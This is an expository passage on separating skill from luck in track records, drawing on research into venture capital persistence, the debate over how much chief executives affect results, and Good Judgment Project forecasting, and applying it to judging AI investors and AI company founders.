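Suppose that access had no effect and that firms differed only in skill. Within a segment, the average firm's companies have a 20% chance of an IPO, and the standard deviation between firms is 3.7 points. The reliability formula then gives a record of ten independent investments a reliability of only 0.08, so each additional early IPO would predict a later IPO rate just 0.8 points higher. Nanda and colleagues found an effect of that size within segments. Skill differences that produce such a small effect would still be valuable, since a firm one standard deviation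 above average would have an IPO rate of almost 24%, compared with 16% for a firm one standard deviation below.

The test with other firms' results suggests that skill is not the whole explanation, because luck alone predicted later success so well. But a firm that began in a hot segment may have gained more than a good name. It may also have learned more about the segment, hired better people, or raised a larger fund. Adjusting for the kinds of deals a firm joins can also remove some of the effect of skill from the estimate, because other investors may invite a firm into their deals for its good judgement. Even after that adjustment, a quarter to two fifths of the persistence within segments remained. On the same assumptions as before, this would fit a standard deviation in skill of about 2 points.

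The study also counts successes without measuring their size, so a company that barely went public counts as much as one that returned a thousand times the investment. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out skill in putting more money into winners and abandoning losers early. They note that many practitioners see the ability to abandon losers as one of the most important differences between the best venture capitalists and average ones.

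Studies of individual deals find lasting differences between firms. Brown, Fei and Robinson (2023), in *Portfolio Management in Private Equity*, extended Korteweg and Sørensen's model to single investments. They attribute 4% to 6% of the variation in a typical investment's return to the firm that made it, close to the 5% assumed earlier for a single bet. For whole funds the share is about 40%. Averaging across deals could explain this increase by itself, since the reliability formula gives 41% for 13 equal, independent deals at 5% each. Brown, Fei and Robinson instead see it as a sign that managers construct their portfolios carefully.

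That 40% is far above the 3.5% that Korteweg and Sørensen found for venture funds. One reason may be that venture results are much noisier than buyout results. Another is that deals within a fund are not independent, so averaging removes less luck than the formula predicts. An investor in venture funds should rely on the lower figure.

A second extension tests whether the firms with the best records are just those that took the most risk. In *Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?*, Juergens, Braun and Dong let firms differ in risk as well as average returns. Firms did differ a lot in risk, but taking more of it did not explain higher expected returns. They estimate a gap of 17 to 21 points at fund level between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles. This is much larger than Korteweg and Sørensen's estimate, partly because it is before fees. Juergens, Braun and Dong also conclude that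 investors need many results to identify a skilled firm.

### Partners, founders and the investors behind the funds

Some of the skill may belong to people rather than firms. Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2015) linked deals to the individual partners responsible for them and, according to Nanda and colleagues, found large and lasting differences between partners of the same firm, with most of the persistence at the partner level. In *Size, returns and performance persistence*, which covers private equity more broadly, Braun, Dorau and colleagues also found evidence of skill in individual managers, and found that successful firms give their best performers more money to invest. A firm's record is therefore a poor guide to a partner who joined last year, or to the firm itself once the partner behind its best deals has left.

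Partner records do not show whether persistence comes from access to good deals, though. Founders often want a particular person on their board, so a partner who changes firms can keep that access.

In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and colleagues found that founders who had taken a venture-backed company public had about a 30% chance of success with their next one, compared with around 20% for both first-time founders and those who had failed before. If the whole ten-point gap is due to skill, a single earlier result has a reliability of roughly 0.1. Gompers and colleagues think skill explains part of the gap, because founders who had started in a good industry at a good time tended to do so again. Nanda and colleagues looked for this kind of timing skill in venture firms and did not find it. But Gompers and colleagues also expect suppliers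 and customers to commit more readily to a founder who seems skilled, which would make success more likely even if the first success had been luck.

The pension funds and endowments that choose among venture firms may also be skilled or lucky. Cavagnaro, Sensoy, Wang and Weisbach (2017) studied these institutions' investments in funds raised between 1991 and 2011. In the published version, *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill at Making Private Equity Investments*, they used a bootstrap to compare the investors' results with those of random choices, and found that more investors did consistently well than would by chance. An investor one standard deviation more skilled than average earned one to two percentage points more a year, and the effect was stronger for venture funds.

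Access could also explain this, since the most popular funds turn investors away. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only first-time funds, which are usually open to anyone, according to Buyouts' *LP outperformance reflects more than just dumb luck*. Some investors still did consistently better than random choice and others consistently worse. This is better evidence of judgement than a good record in funds that few people could enter. Researchers could run a similar test on venture capitalists if they knew which companies had offered shares to whom.

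### Famous investors and AI deals

Founders of sought-after AI companies can choose their investors, and many will prefer one who is already famous. A well-known investor may therefore own shares in several of the best AI companies mainly because of an earlier success that may have had nothing to do with AI.

Judging such a record requires the right base rate. Suppose that 20% of ordinary AI investments succeed, but 40% of those offered to a famous investor do, and that skill raises either rate by half, to 30% or 60%. The famous investor makes ten independent investments and has four successes. Someone who compares this with the ordinary rates gets a likelihood ratio of

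1.5⁴ × (0.7/0.8)⁶ ≈ 2.3

in favour of skill. With the rates for the deals the investor was actually offered, it is

1.5⁴ × (0.4/0.6)⁶ ≈ 0.44.

The same four successes now count against skill, because an unskilled person with such good offers would typically do just as well. Real AI investments also tend to rise and fall together, so either ratio should be closer to 1.

A boom makes it easier to mistake a venture firm's access to deals for skill. Shi and colleagues (2017), cited by Nanda and colleagues, found that well-connected venture firms did better than others only when money was plentiful. If the same holds for AI, famous investors' results depend most on access in the years when those investors look most impressive.

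People deciding whether to invest in a venture fund need not care much why the firm has succeeded. If founders keep offering the firm their best companies, its next fund may do well whether or not its partners have good judgement, as long as the fund does not charge too much or grow too large. The reason matters much more to a government or company that wants a venture capitalist's advice on AI, because it cannot benefit from the adviser's access to deals. The adviser may still have useful knowledge from seeing the private accounts and plans of many AI companies, but someone else with the same documents could offer it too.

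The most informative investments are those an investor made before becoming famous, or in companies that other investors had turned down. A list of the AI companies the investor rejected would help even more, especially if it included reasons written down at the time. Venture firms usually keep such a list, and a prospective investor or client can ask to see it.

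## How much chief executives change results

A venture capitalist can be judged on dozens of investments, but a chief executive usually runs one company at a time, and that company's results also depend on its industry, its existing products and the economy. Since the 1970s, management researchers have tried to separate out these influences and measure the "CEO effect", the share of the differences in company results that is associated with who is in charge.

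Most studies measure results by return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of what the company owns. The researchers collect this figure for hundreds of companies over 10 to 20 years and do a variance decomposition in steps. They first measure how much of the variance they can explain by giving each calendar year its own average. They then add an average for each industry, then for each company and finally for each chief executive. The CEO effect is the extra variance explained at the last step. If a company earns 9% a year under one leader and 3% under the next while nothing else changes, the gap counts toward the CEO effect.

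*Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists earlier American estimates of the CEO effect, which range from 8.7% to 31.6%. Most are between 10% and 20%.

### A CEO effect in random numbers

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that the last step also credits chief executives with luck. Take a company that had two chief executives for four years each, and replace its eight yearly results with random numbers. The averages of the two halves will almost never be equal, and the method attributes the gap between them to the leaders. With k chief executives and n years, the expected size of this false effect is

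(k − 1)/(n − 1),

which is 1/7, or 14%, for this company. If each leader had stayed for 20 years, it would be 1/39, or less than 3%. With a new leader every year it would be 100%.

Fitza used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012. Fitza kept the real record of who ran each company each year but replaced every return on assets with a random number. The CEO effect was 17.7% in the real data and averaged 13.3%, about three quarters as much, over 100 trials with random data. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points of the real effect clearly exceeded chance.

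Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. They left out anyone who had served only one year and also tried multilevel modelling as a second method.

| Source of differences | Step-by-step method, real data | Same, random data | Multilevel method, real data | Same, random data |
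|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 9.3% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Company | 25.8% | 5.8% | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| Chief executive | 18.0% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 0.1% |
| Unexplained | 44.4% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 99.7% |

The 11.0% in the random data follows from the numbers of chief executives, companies and results in the sample. There are 2,228 more chief executives than companies, and 2,228 divided by 20,347 (one less than the number of results) is 11.0%.

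Fitza subtracted that whole figure from the real effect, which removes too much. All the variance in the random data is noise, but the four factors explain 46% of the variance in the real data after Quigley and Graffin correct for the number of averages the method fits, so only 54% is noise. The averages for chief executives would absorb 11% of that noise, or about 6 percentage points, which leaves 12 of the 18. Quigley and Graffin's own correction leaves 13.

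The multilevel method avoids this problem by testing whether a company's results are more alike in two years under the same chief executive than in two years under different ones. Independent random numbers show no such resemblance, so the method estimates almost no CEO effect in them, compared with 21.8% in the real data.

### Whether luck lasts

In his rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) says that the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance under either method, given more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies. The random numbers in his first test were independent from year to year. But in real companies, a lucky event such as a rival's collapse can raise profits for several years, and those years may all fall within one CEO's tenure.

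Suppose again that each company has two chief executives for four years each, that neither has any influence, and that all companies have the same long-run average. This time, luck in one year has a correlation of 0.5 with luck in the next, 0.25 with luck two years later, and so on. Years under the same leader are closer together, so their average correlation is 0.35, compared with 0.11 for years under different leaders. The multilevel method would attribute the difference, 24% of the variance, to chief executives, which is slightly more than Quigley and Graffin found in real companies. The example shows that a multilevel model needs to allow for lasting luck, but it does not show that real leaders have no influence, because the 0.5 is invented.

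If luck is unrelated to ability, luck that lasts a whole tenure always widens the measured differences between leaders. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that their method can't rule out luck that coincides with a tenure, such as when a new chief executive launches a product developed under the previous one, or when Mary Barra inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. They expect such events to cancel out over many chief executives, because luck can hide an outstanding performance as easily as it can create one. That is true of an average, but good and bad luck both add to the variance.

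Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, added year-to-year persistence to the multilevel model. They concluded that recent findings of a much larger CEO effect are spurious, and that Fitza's claim that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance is unwarranted. Their middle position is the most convincing because their model addresses the assumption that divided the two sides. The true share is probably below 22%, since ignoring lasting luck tends to inflate the estimate.

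### Larger estimates and tests of prediction

Hambrick and Quigley argued that the usual method underestimates leaders because it compares them with their company's average over the whole period, which includes their own results. By that standard, Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, looks like a poor chief executive. Their alternative accounts for the company's condition when the leader arrived and how its competitors did during the leader's tenure.

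In *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) applied this alternative to 33,996 yearly results, about seven times as many as in the original study. Even after they corrected for the number of variables, the method attributed about a third of the variance to chief executives. The share was smaller in larger firms, which may be harder for one person to change. It was also smaller for longer tenures, a pattern that luck would produce because it averages out over more years.

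The measured effect also varies with the period and with whether one looks at profits or at investors' expectations. *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* (Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues, 2024) used a multilevel model and found a CEO effect on return on assets of 17.75% in American companies and 26.46% in Chinese ones. For the Chinese companies, it studied board chairs, because they usually make the main decisions. In both countries the effect fell during the global financial crisis and then recovered. The effect on companies' stock market value relative to their book value, which reflects investors' expectations, did the opposite.

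All these studies explain results that the researchers already have. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether information about the chief executive helps predict results that the model has not seen. It uses data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Once the model had information about the firm, adding the chief executive made no substantial difference, and close to 100 other models gave consistent results. This is evidence against a very large and stable CEO effect, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because the model has only a few years of data on each person.

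A later seminar abstract, *Contextualized CEO Effect*, reports that adding written descriptions of leaders and their companies raised the share of variance a model could predict in new data by 3.54 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the company descriptions. A preprint with data up to 2024, *Replication Study of “The Use of Variance Decomposition”*, finds that financial figures matter most for short-term prediction and that the influence of chief executives grows until about the third year. But its data on chief executives include their pay, which partly reflects the company's past performance.

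### Executives who move and executives who fall ill

Researchers have better evidence of cause and effect when the same person runs different companies, or when a leader is away for reasons unrelated to the business. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives from one company to another. If a leader's results in the first job predict those in the second, the first company's products and staff can't easily explain the link. According to Hambrick and Quigley, Bertrand and Schoar found such a correlation for return on assets. Hambrick and Quigley also cite a study by Alison Mackey of 51 firms whose leaders had run at least two companies, in which the CEO effect was 29.2%.

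Boards do not choose these executives at random, though. Mackey concluded that both the leaders and the firms that appoint them are somewhat unusual. A board may hire a turnaround specialist just after an exceptionally bad year. Regression to the mean would then make the specialist look good at one company after another.

In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided the problem of board choice by studying Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalised. Illness is mostly unrelated to a company's prospects, and the same person holds the job before and after. Profitability fell when chief executives were in hospital, but not in the same way when other senior managers were. The effect was larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend heavily on skilled staff.

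This is strong evidence that chief executives matter. However, a company may suffer while its chief executive is away because nobody else has the authority to sign a contract, which would happen with an average leader too. A company's results during a few weeks' hospital stay are also weak evidence of whether its leader was right to build a factory that will open in five years.

### Why influence is not the same as judgement

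Chief executives can change their companies' results without showing any judgement. If two of them each staked their company on a coin toss, and one company earned high profits for a decade while the other nearly failed, both would have caused their company's results. Even a perfect experiment would then find a large CEO effect. In *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022) stress that a larger effect does not mean better chief executives, since it includes unusually bad results as well as unusually good ones. They found a larger effect in privately held Swedish firms than in listed ones. If this also holds for AI companies, the leaders of private ones have more power to help or harm their companies than the leaders of listed ones, which is a reason to examine their judgement more carefully.

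A leader can also do well because they suit a particular company. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* attributes differences in productivity to mismatches between leaders and firms, and finds that no type of leader is better for all firms. It also finds that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference. Where the average tenure is four years, only about one year of results can clearly be credited to the current chief executive, and some of their effect appears under the next one.

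Company boards know much more about their chief executives than outsiders do, but their decisions about pay and dismissal may still reflect luck. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2001) tested this for pay by measuring the part of performance that came from causes outside the leader's control, such as changes in the oil price for oil companies. Pay rose as much for a dollar of lucky profit as for a dollar of profit in general. Companies with stronger oversight, for example from a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck.

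Boards also dismiss chief executives for bad luck. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. It found that boards were twice as likely to force out a chief executive when the industry's performance was at the 10th percentile as when it was at the 90th. Some of this may be reasonable, because a slump can show weaknesses that a boom hid, or require different abilities. But a chief executive who has kept the job and received huge bonuses during an AI boom has not necessarily passed a strict test of skill.

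### How long a company must excel

A long run of success should be better evidence of skill than a large bonus. In *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?*, Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed (2012) used simulations to estimate how long a run must be to rule out chance. They used the records of American companies from 1965 to 2008 to estimate how likely a company at one performance rank was to move to any other rank the next year. They then simulated companies that moved between ranks with these probabilities and had no lasting advantage, and compared them with the real companies.

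Realistic movements matter because a lucky company usually keeps some of its lead the next year. The table shows how many of 1,000 companies would spend every year of a given period in the top fifth by luck if a company there had a 70% chance of still being there a year later, and how many would if ranks were drawn afresh each year.

| Length of period | New ranks every year | 70% chance of staying in the top fifth |
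|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 | 48 |
| 10 years | 0.0001 | 8 |
| 15 years | almost none | 1.4 |
| 20 years | almost none | 0.2 |

With these invented figures, five outstanding years prove very little, and even ten are not conclusive when the company is one of thousands. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed found many more lasting successes among real companies than luck would produce, but they warned that many firms that appear outstanding over five or ten years may have been lucky. Even a run too long to be luck could come from a patent, a brand or a series of good managers, so it is stronger evidence about the company than about any one leader.

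### Founders who run AI companies

If a founder has always run the company, even a very long record cannot separate the founder's effect from the company's. Suppose an AI company does ten points better than its industry's average every year. The founder might add ten points and the company nothing, or the company's early staff and computing contracts might add fifteen and the founder subtract five. Both explanations fit every yearly result equally well. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle explain in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components* that researchers can separate the two effects only if some leaders move between firms and the data track those moves. For the same reason, Quigley and Graffin excluded every company that had only one chief executive during their study period.

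Other senior people may account for some of the success. In a separate study of 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, Bolinger and colleagues found that the other managers also had important effects, though smaller than those of the chief executives. In a young AI company, the researchers who invented a training method may matter more than managers do in the average large firm.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after most employees had threatened to leave. The episode showed how strongly the staff supported him, but five days were far too short for the company's results to change, so it could not serve as a natural experiment on his decisions about technology.

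OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others all bet that models would keep improving if developers trained them with much more computation. Statistically, these bets are close to a single bet, so their success gives little reason to prefer one company's leader to another's.

Choices on which these leaders differed are more useful for judging skill. Two companies may have spent equally heavily on computation while one sold mainly to businesses and the other to the public, or one designed its own chips and the other rented them. Comparing their results removes most of the effect of the shared boom. Luck still has a large effect on any single comparison, but the boom could not explain the record of a leader who did better on many separate choices like these.

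A suitable comparison group for these founders is everyone who raised money to build large AI models between, say, 2016 and 2020, including those who failed. If most who bet on scale failed for lack of money, the survivors' ability to raise money may have mattered more than their view of the technology.

Founders' earlier companies provide another test, particularly if they had nothing to do with AI, because good results at those companies can't have come from the bet on computation.

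Large AI developers also have many research teams, whose leaders change more often than chief executives do. Someone with access to internal records could compare how a team's results changed after it got a new leader with how results changed at the company's other teams over the same months. Departures due to illness or a family move would be the most informative, because regression to the mean distorts the comparison when a leader leaves after a failure or a breakthrough. If a leader joined another developer and the new team also improved relative to other teams there, the case for that person's skill would be stronger.

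## Forecasting skill measured over many questions

Chief executives rarely face the same decision as their rivals at the same time, which makes their judgement hard to compare. In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions and the answers are scored. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched in 2011. It was one of five university teams in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the American intelligence research agency. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), the whole tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

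### How the project worked

Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 1 January 2012. IARPA chose the questions, and the median question was open for 82 days. The four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*).

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons. The project began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to forecast alone, forecast in teams, or trade in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some also received about 45 minutes of training in probability. Anyone who answered 25 questions earned a $150 gift certificate, regardless of accuracy.

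Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. The project used the doubled Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. It averaged the score over every day a question was open, so people who noticed relevant news early scored better. Forecasters who skipped a question received the average score of the others in their condition.

After each season the project invited the top 2% in each condition to become "superforecasters". In the second season it put 60 of them into five elite teams of 12. The table compares their average scores that season with those of two other groups.

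| Group in the second season | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained people in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last.

### Did superforecasters defy regression to the mean?

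Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next and that scores across all forecasters correlated at 0.65 between years. Mellers and colleagues found "no evidence" of regression to the mean in the elite teams' second-season results. The abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes these forecasters as defying expectations of regression two years in a row.

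With a correlation of 0.65, though, a group chosen for its high scores should lose about a third of its lead. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The next year they should average only 1.57 above it, and about 27% of them should make the top 2% again. For 70% to make it again by selection alone, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

Part of the gap could come from how the 70% was counted. Atanasov and colleagues describe a rule under which superforecasters kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary forecasters. Kokotajlo takes the 70% to be the share who placed in the top 2% again, which is the more useful measure of skill. If Kokotajlo is right, something must have made superforecasters more accurate after the project selected them.

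Members of elite teams received a flattering title and equally keen colleagues. On average, they answered 95 questions in the second season and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 61 and 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They were also more likely to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

### How much was selection and how much was treatment

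Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, estimated the effect of an invitation by comparing forecasters who just qualified for one with those who just missed. The two groups had almost the same first-year scores, so luck largely determined who was invited. If their accuracy differed sharply the next year, the invitation was the likely cause.

An invitation raised accuracy by 0.265 points, with a standard error of 0.035. Accuracy was measured in standardised Brier scores, which show how many standard deviations a forecaster is from the average on each question. These distances partly cancel out over many questions, so people's overall averages differ by much less than one point. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found a standard deviation of 0.29 among the averages of 743 ordinary forecasters. On that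 scale, an invitation raised accuracy by about 0.91 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.85 that the top 2% should have lost through regression to the mean.

| Top 2% of forecasters | Average lead over the mean, in standard deviations | Share in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| In the year of selection | 2.42 | 100% |
| A year later, from selection alone | 1.57 | 27% |
| A year later, with the effect of the invitation added | 2.48 | 71% |

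The last row is very close to what the project reported. Superforecasters probably regressed to the mean, with better working conditions and greater effort offsetting the decline. On these figures, selection accounts for a little under two thirds of their lead in the following year, and treatment accounts for the rest.

The split is rough because it combines results from different samples and assumes a bell curve. It also depends on the correlation between years. Atanasov and colleagues found lower correlations between consecutive seasons' rankings among people who never reached the top 2%. Atanasov and Himmelstein report these as 0.37 and 0.44. With a correlation of 0.44, treatment would account for nearly half of the superforecasters' lead. That share is probably too high, because leaving out the best forecasters narrows the range of skill and so lowers the correlation.

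Horowitz and colleagues credit teamwork for the improvement, but people who were invited received the title as well as a team, so the comparison at the cutoff cannot separate the two effects. In the fourth season, 122 superforecasters traded individually in their own prediction market, and 82 of them had come straight from ordinary markets without ever working in an elite team. Prices in their market had an average Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.215 in a market of 404 ordinary traders. This 20% advantage was almost as large as the 23% advantage of elite teams over ordinary ones. Good forecasters evidently did not need to talk to one another to outperform a much larger crowd, although the title may still have motivated them.

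Skill also persists among ordinary forecasters without special treatment. Mellers, Stone and colleagues left superforecasters out of their main analysis and picked the 100 best and 100 worst of the others after only 25 questions had closed. Over the next two years and 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 points apart on average, or almost two standard deviations of forecasters' overall scores. Some of this gap came from working conditions, because many people stayed in the same condition both years. Accuracy correlated 0.30 with being on an ordinary team and 0.17 with training. Together, these two conditions could explain about 12% of the differences between forecasters, and they may also account for some of the 0.65 correlation between years.

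Superforecasters have continued to do well since the tournament. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared forecasts that 219 of them and 14,179 people on a public forecasting website made on the same day for 108 questions. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.166 and the public's was 0.259. Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions, published the white paper, and it compares professionals with members of the public who answered fewer than three of the questions on average. It is good evidence that the superforecasters' advantage lasted, but it can't show how much of it they had before they became professionals.

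### From a year of questions to ten bets

Even very good forecasters can do badly on a single question. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one person by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 or 12 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

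The correlation of 0.65 can be used to estimate how reliably a single question measures skill. People chose which questions to answer, and they answered an average of 48 in the first season and 65 in the second, so the correlation is based on roughly 57 answers per person a year. The reliability of a single question is therefore higher than 0.018, the value the reliability formula gives if each person answered about 100 questions a year.

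| Answers behind the correlation of 0.65 | Reliability of one question | Reliability of ten questions | Questions needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 123 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 215 |

If two forecasters have each answered ten questions and their scores have a reliability of 0.25, the one with the better score is the more skilled forecaster about two times in three. After 57 questions each, this rises to four times in five.

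Ten strategic technology bets would provide less evidence of skill than ten tournament questions, even if each bet were as informative as a question, because the bets often share a common factor. If the correlation between bets is 0.5, ten bets are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the reliability of the track record is about 0.06. Of two executives with such records, the one with the better record would be the better judge only about 58% of the time.

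A strategic bet is probably a worse test of skill than a tournament question, because executives rarely state probabilities and their results also depend on execution and the size of their stakes. Stakes also affected tournament traders' results, since one large trade could decide a season's earnings. Among ordinary forecasters, rankings by earnings correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18 between consecutive seasons, compared with 0.37 and 0.44 for rankings by Brier score. Very high earnings over a whole season were still informative. Atanasov and colleagues found that traders who had reached the top 2% did about as well in elite teams as people who had qualified by Brier score, though only 21 traders had moved into the elite teams that season.

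Evidence of skill also weakens with time. When Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each forecaster's questions into halves, accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on the other. They put the correlation between seasons at about 0.45. The two figures come from different groups and measures, but some decline is plausible because people lose interest, change jobs or stop following the news. If someone makes ten bets over a thirty-year career, their judgement may change a great deal between the first and the last.

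### Signs of skill that appear sooner

Tournament organisers can ask 100 short-term questions and wait for the answers, but someone who needs a forecaster for next month, or for questions that will take 20 years to resolve, needs other evidence of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 possible indicators and tested many of them on 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. For indicators based on forecasting behaviour, they used half of a person's questions to predict accuracy on the other half. In the table, a higher correlation means a stronger association with better accuracy.

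| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy | Needs resolved questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | Yes |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 | No |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 | No |
| Small changes when updating | 0.45 | No |
| Frequent updating | 0.32 | No |
| Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.27 | No |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 | No |
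| Advanced degree | about 0 | No |
| Forecaster's own rating of their expertise | 0.00 | No |

Past accuracy is clearly the best indicator, but closeness to the crowd does surprisingly well. The measure has the same form as a Brier score, with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome:

distance from the crowd = 2 × (own probability − crowd's probability)².

If the crowd's forecast is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.02 and one who says 20% scores 0.50. Scoring against the crowd works because its combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein used a crowd of ordinary forecasters and gave more weight to those who updated often. They suggest that a panel of superforecasters might provide a better standard.

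When all the indicators that need no resolved questions were combined, closeness to the crowd on first forecasts received the most weight. It improved predictions even when people's accuracy on other questions was known. Confident first forecasts and frequent updating also helped. The best candidates therefore tended to agree with the crowd about which way a question would go, but with more confidence.

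For technology strategy, this indicator has the drawback of penalizing accurate forecasts that differ from the crowd's. Suppose the crowd gives a new kind of battery a 10% chance of success, but a chemist correctly sees that the chance is 60%. She gets a poor score of 0.50, while someone who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that such measures may miss accurate people with unusual views. They also cite a study in which the measures were slightly better at distinguishing among poor forecasters than among strong ones. An employer could reasonably use them to exclude careless candidates, but not to find people who will be right when nearly everyone else is wrong.

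Judging forecasters by how they update is less of a problem for people with unusual views, because someone can start far from the crowd and still respond to news with frequent, modest revisions. A person who jumps from 20% to 80% and back again has probably overreacted at least once. But frequent, small revisions are only correlated with accuracy, so a poor forecaster would not necessarily improve by making smaller changes. And if employers started to reward small changes, candidates could easily fake them.

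Tests of reasoning can identify promising people before they have made any forecasts. Given the single-question reliability of 0.03, a correlation of 0.27 is equivalent to about three or four resolved questions. So a short test is useful when there is no record, but a modest number of scored forecasts is more informative. The advantage of intelligence may also shrink with practice. In Mellers and colleagues' 2015 study, scores on a test of visual patterns correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50.

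A short test of coherence, which checks whether a person's probabilities fit together, may be more informative. Someone who gives a product a 30% chance of launching by June and a 20% chance of launching by December has made a logical mistake, because any launch by June is also a launch by December. Among 75 people who forecast 11 events, scores on an 18-item version of the test correlated with accuracy at 0.50, and scores on a nine-item version at 0.39. With so few people, the true correlation for the longer test could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.65.

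All these correlations depend on how much the people in the sample differ. In a later tournament that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 among volunteers and, in the following season, at 0.54 among paid online workers. A reasoning test would probably be less useful for ranking the heads of AI laboratories than the general public, because nearly all the laboratory heads would do well.

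Questionnaires about thinking style were weak indicators of forecasting skill. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts had found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. In the Good Judgment Project, whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs had no significant relationship with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that once a questionnaire becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good. They recommend observing behavior, such as how often forecasters change their minds, instead of asking forecasters how open-minded they are.

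### Bias, information and noise

Two people with the same Brier score can be poor forecasters for different reasons. Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, developed a statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias, lack of information, and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Forecasters lack information to the extent that their forecasts don't follow the evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as giving a higher probability when in a good mood.

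As a simplified example, suppose the best available evidence gives half of the events in a contest a 30% chance and the other half a 70% chance. The table shows the expected scores of four forecasters on the project's scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 30% or 70%, as the evidence suggests | 0.42 |
| Biased | always 10 points too high | 0.44 |
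| Noisy | 20 points too high or too low, at random | 0.50 |
| Uninformed | always 50% | 0.50 |

The noisy and the uninformed forecaster have the same score, but only the noisy one knows anything about the events. If an employer averaged the forecasts of ten noisy forecasters whose errors were independent, the expected score would improve from 0.50 to about 0.43, nearly as good as the ideal forecaster's. Averaging would not improve the score of ten people who always say 50%, or remove a bias that all ten shared.

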